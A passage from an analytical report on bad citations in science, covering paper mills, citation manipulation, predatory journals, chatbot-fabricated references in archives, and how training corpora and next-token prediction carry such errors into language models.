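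Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on 2,202 retracted mill papers and 2,202 presumably genuine ones. In a first test, it caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the genuine ones. In a second test, on papers that image experts had collected, it caught the same share and wrongly flagged only 0.9%. The model flagged 9.87% of cancer papers. Applying the correction for false alarms used for quotation errors gives an estimate of about 6.7% of cancer papers coming from mills with the first test's error rates, and 10.4% with the second's.

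Both figures assume that the program treats ordinary papers as it treated the genuine ones in the tests. Those papers were not typical, since many came from Nordic institutions or from elite journals such as *Cell*. The program might wrongly flag a far larger share of average papers on fashionable topics, and a false-alarm rate near 10% could account for every flag. Against that explanation, it flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before mills were common, compared with over 15% in the early 2020s. But most of its training examples came from 2013–2023, so it may simply not recognize older writing as similar to them.

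The risk that the program is unfair to Chinese authors is harder to dismiss. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, which suggests that it was not flagging Chinese writing indiscriminately. But most of the mill papers in the tests were Chinese, so most of the misses would have been Chinese either way. A better check would test the program on many ordinary Chinese papers that experts had verified as genuine.

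Barnett's citation study found that the flagged papers also differed from other papers in ways that do not depend on writing style. They received 50–100% more citations within one to three years of publication, but had fewer readers and fewer online visits, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026). They mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers. *Fake Papers from Paper Mills Get Twice the Citations of Real Ones*, a Chinese news report (Xu, 2026), describes how this could inflate a journal's standing. At the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, flagged papers may have raised the two-year citation rate by 10–21% a year. The journal's publisher is reviewing the findings.

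Adam Day, who founded the research-integrity company Clear Skies, objected that the program's false alarms might have affected the result. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers may well be genuine, but that the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to hold. A large sample would not correct the result if the false alarms fell mainly on papers about popular topics, which attract more citations honestly. But those papers should also attract more readers, and the flagged ones attracted fewer. One would expect more citations and fewer readers if people were adding the citations without reading the papers.

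Estimates for all of science vary widely. The 32,786 suspected mill papers are about 0.01% of the OpenAlex catalogue, which includes work from long before mills existed. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues mention two other estimates, one of 11% of papers in 2020 and another of 1.5–2%. Mill papers are numerous, and cancer research has an unusually large share of them, but nobody has a reliable figure for the literature as a whole.

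### Other ways to pad a reference list

Researchers can also trade citations without a mill. In a *citation ring*, members cite one another to make their work look more influential. Fisch (2026) describes this practice in *Uncovering a "Citation Ring"*. A ring is difficult to prove from citation counts alone, because people in a small specialty often cite one another for good reasons. Someone has to read the papers and judge whether they needed those references.

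Editors and reviewers can demand citations. *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012) reports a survey with nearly 7,000 respondents in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About one in five said that an editor had pressed them to add references to the editor's own journal without pointing to any gap in the paper. More than half said they would add superfluous references before submitting to a journal known for this, so such a journal can gain citations without asking for them. Reviewers can also demand citations to their own papers, with little risk if they are anonymous. But journals choose reviewers who have worked on the subject, and sometimes the paper they recommend does belong in the references.

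Citations are also sold in bulk. *Horizons* reports a price of $1,000 for 100. Google Scholar, a free search engine that shows citation totals on researchers' profiles, is an attractive target because it counts citations from preprints, which are papers posted online before any peer review. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues describe posing as a fictional author and buying 50 citations from a seller.

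A publisher can add citations without changing the paper. When a journal publishes an article, it sends a record of the article, including its references, to a registry, and citation databases count the references in that record. Lonni Besançon, Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues found journals whose records contained references that did not appear in the articles. They call these *sneaked references*. In one publisher's journals, at least 9% of the recorded references were sneaked, and they mostly benefited a few researchers. People who read the article won't see these references, because they exist only in the database.

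A case reported in 2026 combined plagiarism with citation padding. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* recounts how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a reworded copy of her own preprint while checking who had cited her work. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, and three of them had the same affiliations as O'Brien and her two coauthors. The text read as if a chatbot had rephrased the original, but the references included many works unrelated to its subject.

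O'Brien's coauthor Grischa Liebel then looked at one of the works that had gained from this, a conference paper with 91 citations, all but four of them from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were on SSRN, a preprint server owned by Elsevier, and Liebel quickly found the originals they had copied. He found no reference to the conference paper in any of the arXiv preprints that supposedly cited it. SSRN has since removed all fifteen fakes. Two researchers whose work the fakes cited deny any involvement and say they asked for the papers' removal. Their denials may be true, since, as Liebel points out, anyone could use the same method to make a colleague look guilty.

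These fakes would pass a check for whether the cited works exist, because the references were real. Competent researchers wrote the text around them.

### Predatory journals

A *predatory journal* takes publication fees and gives little or no real peer review. A paper mill instead sells papers and authorship, though the two can do business together. Common warning signs of a predatory journal include false claims about who edits it, mass emails asking for submissions, promises to accept papers within days, and made-up measures of quality. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a report of 20,000 journals that advertise dubious impact factors.

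*Predatory journals: no definition, no defence* (Grudniewicz et al., 2019) gives a definition of predatory journals that a group of experts agreed on. It includes features such as misleading information, lack of transparency and aggressive solicitation. The experts left out the quality of peer review because review usually happens in private and outsiders cannot assess it.

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, made the best-known attempt to identify such journals. He kept a public list of publishers and journals he considered predatory, which he took down in January 2017. Universities and researchers relied on it heavily. Critics objected that one man decided who went on the list. They also said that some of his criteria, such as poor English on a website, concerned appearances and counted against small publishers in poorer countries. Beall was openly hostile to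 open-access publishing, in which authors often pay so that everyone can read a paper for free. Being listed could badly damage a publisher, which had no independent body to appeal to.

A test by the journalist John Bohannon gave some support to both Beall's defenders and his critics. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), Bohannon sent versions of a fake cancer paper with obvious scientific flaws to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. Among the publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision, 82% accepted. Beall was good at finding publishers with weak review, but almost one in five of those he listed rejected the paper. Journals outside Beall's list also accepted it, and Bohannon did not test subscription journals, so the result does not show how much worse the listed ones were.

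Poor peer review at predatory journals is weaker evidence of bad citations than it seems. Authors choose their references before any reviewer sees the paper, and many people who publish in these journals are inexperienced or badly advised, not dishonest. Reviewers at good journals also miss many quotation errors, and prestigious journals do only slightly better than others.

*Stop this waste of people, animals and money* (Moher, Shamseer and colleagues, 2017) examined nearly 2,000 biomedical articles from suspected predatory journals and found that they often left out basic information about how the researchers had done the work. This evidence about the quality of the papers also doesn't show whether these journals have more mismatched citations than others. To find out, readers would need to check citing sentences against their sources, both in these journals and in papers on similar subjects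 in other journals, without knowing which journal each sentence came from.

### How detection works, and what it misses

Screening programs check for odd wording, suspicious links and improbable groups of authors. The best-known sign in the text is a *tortured phrase*, a strange substitute for a standard term, such as "unrefined information" for "raw data". Tortured phrases appear when someone runs copied text through software that swaps words for synonyms to evade plagiarism checkers. They are useful evidence because a competent scientist would almost never write them. But a modern chatbot can reword a paper and keep the technical terms, as the copies of O'Brien's preprint show, so searching for tortured phrases will probably catch more old mill papers than new ones.

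Citations of retracted papers can also reveal a mill. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A paper mill detection model based on citation manipulation paradigm*, trained a program on papers' titles and the citations between them, and it classified 82% of papers correctly. However, journals took a median of almost three and a half years to retract the 416 papers that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues studied, and until then citing one of them didn't look suspicious. Honest researchers also cite papers that turn out to be fraudulent, so a single such citation is weak evidence of a mill. A group of papers that repeatedly cite one another and cite few other papers is stronger evidence.

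Publishers, including Springer Nature, also screen submitted manuscripts for off-topic references. In the torvadine example, this check should catch Reference C, the wheat paper, but miss Reference B, the blood-pressure trial. It would also miss a paid citation to a paper on the right subject, and it may flag an honest author who borrows a statistical method from a distant field.

Porter and McIntosh look at the authors instead. Colleagues usually publish together more than once, but strangers who bought places on the same paper probably won't. If a young researcher has many coauthors and almost none of them have worked with one another, the pattern suggests bought authorship. Researchers whom this method linked to suspicious networks were connected to 37% of the papers that another screening site had identified from tortured phrases and questionable references. This overlap gives the method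 some support from independent evidence. But some statisticians also work with many unconnected teams, and an honest scientist may have a coauthor who bought a place without telling anyone. Porter and McIntosh therefore want a person to investigate each case before anyone suffers consequences.

Programs that score writing style can do well in tests and still give misleading totals. In *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025) built one that identified mill papers with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They also tried a statistical method that estimates the share of mill text in a whole collection, but it reported up to 15% for a collection that had none. Its percentages are therefore unreliable, though it may still show whether the problem is growing, because the same error affects every year.

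Publishers keep many of their checks secret to stop mills from adapting to them, so outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, says its research-integrity unit rejects around 40,000 manuscripts a year, more than a quarter of those it receives. Authors can send a rejected manuscript to a journal with fewer checks.

### Where one network's papers ended up

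Starting in 2019, papers appeared whose authors listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as their affiliation. Retraction Watch exposed the network in 2022, and its article *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes it as a scheme for selling authorship. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of 120 of these papers, found them in established journals from 12 publishers. Half had at least 41 citations, and only five had none.

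McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, tracked citations to nearly 2,000 papers from the network in documents that affect people outside universities. Policy documents cited 57 of the papers (about 3%), clinical guidelines cited 12, and patents cited 480 (about a quarter).

These numbers measure how widely the papers were cited, not how much harm they did. A patent often lists earlier work only to show how the invention differs from it, and a guideline may mention a study in passing. Some of the papers may also contain sound research, with a few people having paid to be listed as authors. Judging the harm would require reading the guidelines that cite the 12 papers and checking whether any recommendation would change without those papers.

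If one of those papers does contain invented results, a guideline can still cite it accurately. The citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, because the fault is in the source and not in how the guideline reports it.

Exposure did little to stop the people involved. McIntosh traced 278 authors from the network after 2022 and found that more than 90% had kept publishing and 23% had links to a research grant.

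## How bad citations enter training corpora

A bad citation can affect pretraining only if it remains when the paper becomes training text. Developers first obtain the paper, then convert it to plain text, remove duplicates, and discard whatever they judge to be poor. At each step, a citation can stay intact, break or disappear.

### Obtaining the papers

Many papers enter training corpora through a *crawler*, a program that follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl is a public collection of such pages. According to *Analyse de l’impact des restrictions d’accès à l’information scientifique* (Viseur, 2025), about 60% of the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, came from Common Crawl.

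Developers can also download whole archives. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, took 14.4% of its text from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and 9% from the preprint server arXiv. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus of eight terabytes that draws on both archives and adds 6.3 million papers from peS2o, a cleaned version of S2ORC. The Allen Institute for AI assembled S2ORC for research on scientific text. S2ORC started with 81.1 million papers but had the full text of only 8.1 million. For most of the rest, it had an abstract, bibliographic details and references.

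Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025) found papers for *Common Corpus* through OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. The scientific part of the corpus has about 19 million documents. They selected papers by license because they wanted text that anyone may legally reuse. A paper's license doesn't indicate whether it was peer reviewed, so an article in a predatory journal qualifies if its license permits reuse.

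Publishers also sell access to their papers. Viseur mentions a deal between Taylor & Francis and Microsoft, and another between Wiley and an undisclosed buyer. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their corpora, so outsiders do not know which papers these contain, whether the reference lists are kept, or whether anyone checks for retractions. The processing steps described below come from open corpora, and commercial developers may use different ones.

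### What happens to the references

Most papers circulate as PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but usually not whether it belongs to a heading, a paragraph or a reference. Many corpus builders use a program called GROBID to work this out, but it makes mistakes. When Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran it on papers from computational linguistics conferences for *HalluCitation Matters*, it sometimes found only about 10 of a paper's 50 references because it missed the ones on later pages. Structured files are more reliable. PubMed Central stores each article as XML, a format that labels every part, and most arXiv authors upload the LaTeX source from which they typeset the paper.

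Processing can also create errors that the author never made. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose listed authors did not match the official record of the cited work. In 229 of them, the reference printed in the PDF was correct and only the digital library's copy was wrong. A corpus built from such records would contain errors that readers of the papers could not find. It could also include sneaked references, which appear in the records but not in the papers.

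Corpora differ in how they treat citations after text extraction. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), which builds a dataset from S2ORC, shows that S2ORC keeps each paper's bibliography and marks where every in-text citation begins and ends. Users can therefore keep the citations or remove them. *SciLaD* (2025) describes an open scientific corpus that keeps the in-text markers as printed but leaves out formulas and the contents of tables. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a medical corpus, drawn partly from S2ORC, whose builders removed web addresses and references by searching for their typical patterns. Kandpal and colleagues converted PubMed Central's XML and arXiv's LaTeX to text with general-purpose tools, and their account of the conversion does not mention reference lists.

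These choices determine what a model can learn from a bad citation. The sentence about torvadine and strokes, for example, has four references. If the corpus keeps the whole paper, the text includes the claim, the markers and, thousands of words later, four full entries, including the wheat paper and the invented article. If the corpus keeps the markers but not the list, all that remains of the invented article is a surname and a year, or just "[4]", which has the same form as the marker for the stroke trial. If the corpus drops both, the model trains on a confident claim with no source.

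Removing citation markers can also leave sentences ungrammatical. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* gives the example of a sentence that begins "The work of", followed by the authors' names. Without the names it reads "The work of has shown this in previous work". The dataset's builders avoided this by using only sentences with the citation at the end, but a corpus builder who wants the full text can't do that.

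### What the filters check

The next step is to remove duplicates, because repeated text wastes training and encourages models to memorize it. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes a scientific corpus that lost 22% of its documents at this stage. Its builders used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers so that a computer can compare millions of documents quickly. They calculated 112 numbers per document, in 14 groups of 8, and two documents count as likely duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. Let *s* be the number of word sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that occur in either. The chance of a match is then

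P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 92% when *s* is 0.8 and 5% when it is 0.5, so the method catches most near-copies and leaves most documents that only partly overlap.

Neither method removes a bad reference that many authors have copied, because the papers around it differ. They may not catch paper-mill templates either. Suppose a mill takes a finished manuscript and changes only the name of the gene, which occurs once every 30 words. Each change alters every 20-gram that contains the name, or 20 out of every 30, so only a third stay the same, far below the 90% threshold. A corpus could then contain the same argument and reference list dozens of times, each time about a different gene.

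Quality filters come next, and most of them look for damaged or unwanted text. Kandpal and colleagues removed toxic passages, documents in other languages or full of scanning errors, and boilerplate such as page numbers and license statements. Langlais and colleagues also concentrated on scanning errors, personal information and toxicity. The *Data Darwinism* team discarded files under 8 kilobytes and those with more than half their characters garbled, then used a small model to label the rest and dropped material with no educational value, such as advertisements. A fabricated reference passes all of these tests because it consists of ordinary surnames and plausible title words in good English. None of the filters these teams describe checks whether a paper has been retracted or compares a citing sentence with its source.

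*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) comes closest to such a check. It used a language model to score papers from 1 to 10 on qualities that included rigor and support for the claims, and kept the roughly 356,000 that scored 8 or more. But the model judged each paper on its own text, so while it might detect an experiment too weak for its conclusion, it could hardly detect that a cited work is about something else. The paper also applied this test only to papers for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. For the much larger set used in continued pretraining, about 1.8 million papers, a small model rejected only the clearly defective ones.

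The same pipeline discards errata, the notices in which journals correct published mistakes, because they are short and make little sense without the papers they correct. This leaves the original mistakes in the corpus without their corrections.

Checking for retractions would miss many recent mill papers, because journals take years to retract them. The peS2o papers in the Common Pile run up to October 2024, so a check on the day of collection would have missed most mill papers from the preceding few years. Later retractions have no effect unless somebody updates the corpus and trains a new model on it.

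### Which journals turn crawlers away

Web crawls may collect a larger share of the pages of weak journals, because those journals are less likely to ask crawlers to stay out. A website can do this by listing the unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. In 2024 and 2025, many publishers listed GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl.

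Viseur compared these files between predatory journals on Beall's list and journals in the Norwegian register of scientific publications. The register puts ordinary academic journals at level 1, the best at level 2, and publications that did not qualify, such as popular magazines and some predatory journals, at level 0. Viseur separately examined the 50 web domains that host the most journals, which belong largely to big publishers.

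| Type of site | Sites | Block GPTBot | Block CCBot | Block Google-Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory journals | 1,134 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 0 | 4,070 | 3.39% | 1.89% | 1.77% |
| Level 1, ordinary journals | 7,169 | 7.04% | 5.36% | 5.33% |
| Level 2, top-ranked journals | 537 | 27.37% | 15.08% | 17.88% |
| The 50 largest domains | up to 50 | 48.39% | 19.35% | 32.26% |

The figure for predatory journals represents two sites. The owners of predatory journal sites may not have thought about crawlers, since a quarter of these sites had no robots.txt file, compared with a tenth of the top-ranked ones.

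Viseur concludes that corpora could suffer from a "validation bias", meaning too much text with little scientific checking. The difference in blocking may have only a modest effect on a corpus. If GPTBot visited every site that allows it and collected the same amount of text from each, it would cover 99.8% of predatory sites and 72.6% of top-ranked ones. This would raise the weight of predatory journals relative to top-ranked ones by a factor of about 1.4. Relative to the 50 largest domains, the factor would be about 1.9. Counting by site also doesn't account for how much text each site holds, because a large publisher may keep thousands of journals on one domain, while a predatory journal often has its own small site.

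Several other factors could make the effect larger or smaller. Beall's list is old, so many of today's predatory journals are not on it. Crawlers can ignore the file, which is only a request, and some publishers use technical barriers that Viseur did not measure. ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform, blocked Viseur's program from reading even the file. Licensing deals bring in papers from publishers that block crawlers, though probably only for companies that can afford them. Many good papers also reach corpora through PubMed Central and arXiv, whatever the journal's own site permits. A site that allows crawlers may still keep its articles behind a paywall, or publish text that a later filter removes. To find out whether predatory journals are overrepresented, somebody would have to count their articles in a corpus.

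### References to papers that do not exist

Language models are the newest source of bad citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN and PubMed Central. Their program searched for the cited titles in two large catalogues and found 95.1% of them. The team then removed references to non-academic works such as news articles, corrected titles the program had misread, and searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a final search in Google Scholar reduced that further.

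An unmatched reference may still be real, because no catalogue is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to identify individual fabrications. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they took that level as the normal rate of catalogue gaps and typing errors. They attributed any later excess to language models.

| Source | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 |
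|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |

These four sources gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Most of the affected papers had only a few fabricated references among many good ones, which is consistent with authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all. Papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. These are correlations, and the excess could partly reflect catalogues becoming slower to list new work, though that alone would not explain why papers with more AI-sounding prose have more missing references.

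Existing checks stop only some bad citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after peer review.

A second audit reached a far lower figure for medicine. Maxim Topaz, a health-data researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues published it in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They took nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and checked the references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the two usual identifiers for a paper. If the identifier led to a different work, they searched for the cited title in several databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the team checked about 97.1 million references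 and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Comparing the two audits requires expressing both rates per reference. Lin (2026) interviewed Topaz for the Chinese press in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* and gives the rate in early 2026 as 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The audit checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 0.14 per 1,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive, a few months earlier, is 2.7 per 1,000, almost 20 times as high.

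Much of the gap probably comes from which references the Lancet team could check. They left out every reference without an identifier, about 28 million, and invented papers are less likely to have one because publishers often add identifiers by looking the paper up. According to Practical Neurology, the team measured how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Their number is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is closer to a full count, but it depends on the assumption that nothing else pushed up the unmatched share after 2022. Both audits show a sharp rise, but neither proves that a chatbot wrote any particular reference. Topaz's team mention paper mills and deliberate fraud as other possible sources.

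Sakai and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by checking the references themselves. They covered all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. A program picked out references that were listed as papers from arXiv or these conferences but whose titles matched nothing in the databases, and people then searched for each one by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source. Twenty papers from 2024 had at least one fabricated reference (0.28%), compared with 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

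Hand-checking showed that only 5% of the 2,256 papers in which the program flagged a single reference contained a fabricated one, while every paper with nine or more flagged references did. Denny and colleagues found a similar rise on a smaller scale at the main computing education conference, from 3 confirmed fabricated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### How fabricated references can come back

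Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which language models invent references, authors publish them, and developers train new models on the papers. They found fabricated references in archives including PubMed Central and arXiv, which supply text to the Pile and the Common Pile. When Topaz's team did their audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

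Fabricated references can also spread from paper to paper before any model trains on them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so an author who searches for an invented title may find it listed and take the listing as proof that the paper exists. Sakai and colleagues traced one such case, in which a conference paper cited "Distraction-based attack prompts" as an ACL 2024 paper. ACL 2024 published no such paper, yet Google Scholar had an entry for it, and another paper has cited it too. The misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied spread in much the same way, although the misprinted references pointed to real papers.

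Zhao and colleagues found that the number of these phantom entries in Google Scholar is growing. Their method would miss some of the most widely cited ones, because they accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that researchers whom AI appears to have invented, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, also keep turning up in the academic record.

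There is good evidence that fabricated references are in the archives, that some authors copy them, and that corpus builders use these archives. There is much less evidence that the references remain in the training data and that models learn from them. Zhao and colleagues state that future models will learn today's fabrications, but they did not test this. Nobody seems to have searched a training corpus for references already known to be fabricated, although this would be fairly easy with an open corpus and a list like the one the Lancet team compiled. Corpus builders who strip out reference lists would remove the invented titles and keep only the citation markers. Counting references in papers also can't show whether a model would fabricate more often after training on them.

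The references add little text. If each of the 146,932 is 50 tokens long, they total about 7 million tokens, while the scientific part of Common Corpus alone has 281 billion.

### How the two kinds of error compare

Fabricated references have attracted most of the recent attention, but ordinary misreporting is far more common. Consider 1,000 references in biomedical papers published in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues' excess for PubMed Central gives the number of fabricated ones:

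1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7

For quotation errors, the best rates are Baethge and Jergas's, which count citing sentences. Papers cite each reference about 1.56 times, so 1,000 references correspond to about 1,560 citing sentences. With major errors in 8.0% of them and errors of any kind in 16.9%, this gives:

1,560 × 0.080 ≈ 125 major errors

1,560 × 0.169 ≈ 264 errors of any kind

For every fabricated reference, then, there are more than 40 citing sentences that seriously misreport a real source.

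This comparison treats the whole excess in PubMed Central as fabricated and ignores references that people invented before 2023, which are part of the baseline. It assumes that papers from 2025 misreport their sources as often as the older papers that readers checked by hand. AI tools could have changed that rate in either direction, since a chatbot can misdescribe a paper but can also summarize one that the author would otherwise have cited unread. The comparison also assumes that the journals in those studies resemble the ones in PubMed Central, and that the ratio of 1.56 holds there. Finally, it counts errors rather than references, and two errors may involve the same reference. This makes little difference, because the older review counted references and found major errors in 11.9%, or 119 per 1,000.

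The largest uncertainty is the error rate. A new study would probably find a rate between 2% and 26%, which corresponds to about 31 to 406 major errors. Even 31 is more than ten times the number of fabricated references. Fabrication has probably increased since August 2025, but it would have to grow more than fortyfold to match the central estimate for major errors. On SSRN, where the excess was seven times as high as in PubMed Central, there would be about 19 fabricated references per 1,000.

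Quotation errors probably outnumber chatbot-invented references by even more in a real training corpus. A corpus like the Common Pile contains papers going back to 1970, and readers have found quotation errors at a similar rate throughout the decades they have studied. Invented references from chatbots appear only in papers from the last few years. If half of a corpus's biomedical references came from papers published before 2023, and the rest had the August 2025 rate, the corpus would have about 1.4 invented references per 1,000 instead of 2.7, but still about 125 major quotation errors.

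## What predicting the next token can teach about citing

A bad citation that survives conversion and filtering reaches the model as a sequence of tokens to predict. What the model learns from it depends on the pretraining loss, which rewards predicting the reference that authors tend to put at that point in the text.

### What the loss rewards at a citation

Suppose that many papers in a corpus state that torvadine prevents strokes, and that each follows the claim with a reference. Let q(r) be the share of these papers that cite reference r, and let p(r) be the probability that the model gives to r. The average loss at the citation is

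−Σ q(r) log p(r)

The expected training loss is lowest when the model gives each reference the same probability that writers cite it in that context, so training pushes the model towards the writers' habits, including their mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as learning a mixture of all the people who wrote its training data, with each person weighted by how much of the text in that context is theirs.

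The loss even penalizes a model for citing more accurately than the papers in its training data. Suppose 70 of 100 papers cite the stroke trial, which is the right source, and the other 30 each cite a different wrong paper. A model that matches these shares has an average loss of 1.63, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the stroke trial a probability of 97% and each wrong paper 0.1% has a higher loss, 2.09, because it gives so little probability to the wrong citations.

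When the model predicts a reference, its input is the citing paper up to that point, not the text of the cited paper. The stroke trial and the blood-pressure trial are separate documents, which the model processed at other times if the corpus contains them at all. The loss therefore does not depend on whether the source supports the claim. If most authors cite the blood-pressure trial, that is the right prediction, and information about what the trial measured would not lower the loss.

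The form of a citation also affects how much a model can learn from it. A model can easily predict the marker "[4]" after "[3]" without learning anything about the source. An author and year after the claim are more informative. An entry in the reference list comes thousands of words after the claim, and the most useful clues for predicting it are the citing paper's subject and, in many lists, alphabetical order. A model can probably learn which papers belong to a topic more easily than it can learn which of them supports a given sentence.

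*Galactica* (2022), which describes a language model for science built by Meta, tested citing as a prediction task. The team gave the model a passage that ended with a marker for the start of a reference, and the model generated the reference. Larger versions were more accurate, and the spread of works they cited was closer to that of real authors, as training on next-token prediction should produce. But a citation counted as accurate if it matched the author's, even if the author had chosen badly.

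### How a model might still learn what supports a claim

Most authors cite sources that support their claims, so knowing what the sources contain can help a model predict references. Suppose a paper cites a trial for a finding about torvadine and kidney failure that no earlier paper has cited. The model has no earlier citations of the finding to copy, but it can still predict the reference if it was trained on the trial report and linked the finding to the trial's authors and title. Training rewards knowledge of sources indirectly, and only to the extent that authors cite them accurately.

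In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can name the documents they learned from without looking anything up. They continued the pretraining of two small Qwen-2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and newly written documents, with each document's title added at the end. They then trained the models to answer questions and name the source. The models could copy a title for a passage they had memorized, but they rarely learned to connect a title with a fact when it was worded differently. Putting the titles closer to the facts helped only slightly.

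A large set of generated exercises did help. Some named a document and asked for facts from it, while others gave a reworded fact and asked for the document. The exercises raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points, and the share was still rising when they reached 16 times the size of the original corpus. Larger models cited more precisely, so today's leading models probably link facts to their sources better than these did. Even so, the experiment suggests that training on a paper does not by itself teach a model when to cite it.

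Ordinary papers already contain something like the second kind of exercise. Each citing sentence restates a finding in new words and names a source. A model may learn more about which paper goes with which claim from these sentences than from the cited papers, although nobody seems to have compared the two. If so, much of what a model learns about sources comes from the people who cited them, including their misreadings.

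### Scattered errors and copied errors

A model that matches authors' habits may still make mistakes more or less often than they do, because its error rate also depends on how it chooses from the probabilities it has learned. Developers control this choice with a setting called *temperature*, T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the model produces each reference as often as authors did. Lower temperatures favor the most likely reference, and its probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

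The table applies this to 100 papers that make the same claim. It treats each reference as a single choice and assumes that the model has learned the authors' shares exactly.

| What the 100 papers cite | Model is right at T = 1 | Model is right at T = 0.5 | Model is right as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cite the right source, 30 cite 30 different wrong ones | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 40 cite the right source, 60 cite 60 different wrong ones | 40% | 96% | 100% |
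| 40 cite the right source, 60 copy the same wrong one | 40% | 31% | 0% |

A model that picks the most likely reference is always right in the first row, although 30% of the authors were wrong, and always wrong in the last row, although 40% were right. The second and third rows have the same error rate but opposite results. At low temperature, the result depends only on whether any single wrong source has more citations than the right one, so the model drops errors scattered across many sources and amplifies an error that enough authors copied.

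*Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of the first result. A model that learns from one source that is usually right and otherwise answers at random will do better than that source if the temperature is low enough. Abreu and colleagues got the same effect by training a model on simulated experts with independent errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that a small model assigned 59% of the probability to correct mathematical solutions when the alternatives were random errors, but generally showed no preference for correct solutions when the errors followed one consistent rule.

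Authors make both kinds of citation error. A slip of memory or a miscopied identifier usually produces a mistake that nobody else makes. But authors copy many references from other papers, and some misuses of a source become standard, as with the 1980 letter on addiction in hospital patients.

Only about 8% of citing sentences in medicine contain a major error, so for most claims, the source cited most often is probably the right one. A model that picks the most likely reference could therefore cite better than the average author. Its remaining errors would be on claims that a field usually attributes to the wrong source. Readers would find these errors hard to notice because other papers would give the same reference.

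Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a subject often share misconceptions about it, so their errors do not cancel out. A model can still do well if the people who know the subject write most of the text about it. This should help with many scientific claims, since specialists write most of the papers about them. It would not have helped with the claim about β amyloid in muscle disease, because the specialists neglected the contrary evidence.

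The table is simpler than real text. Many claims appear in only a few papers, so there is no majority to learn. And if careful papers cite one source and careless papers another, the model may learn both habits and follow the one that fits the text it is continuing.

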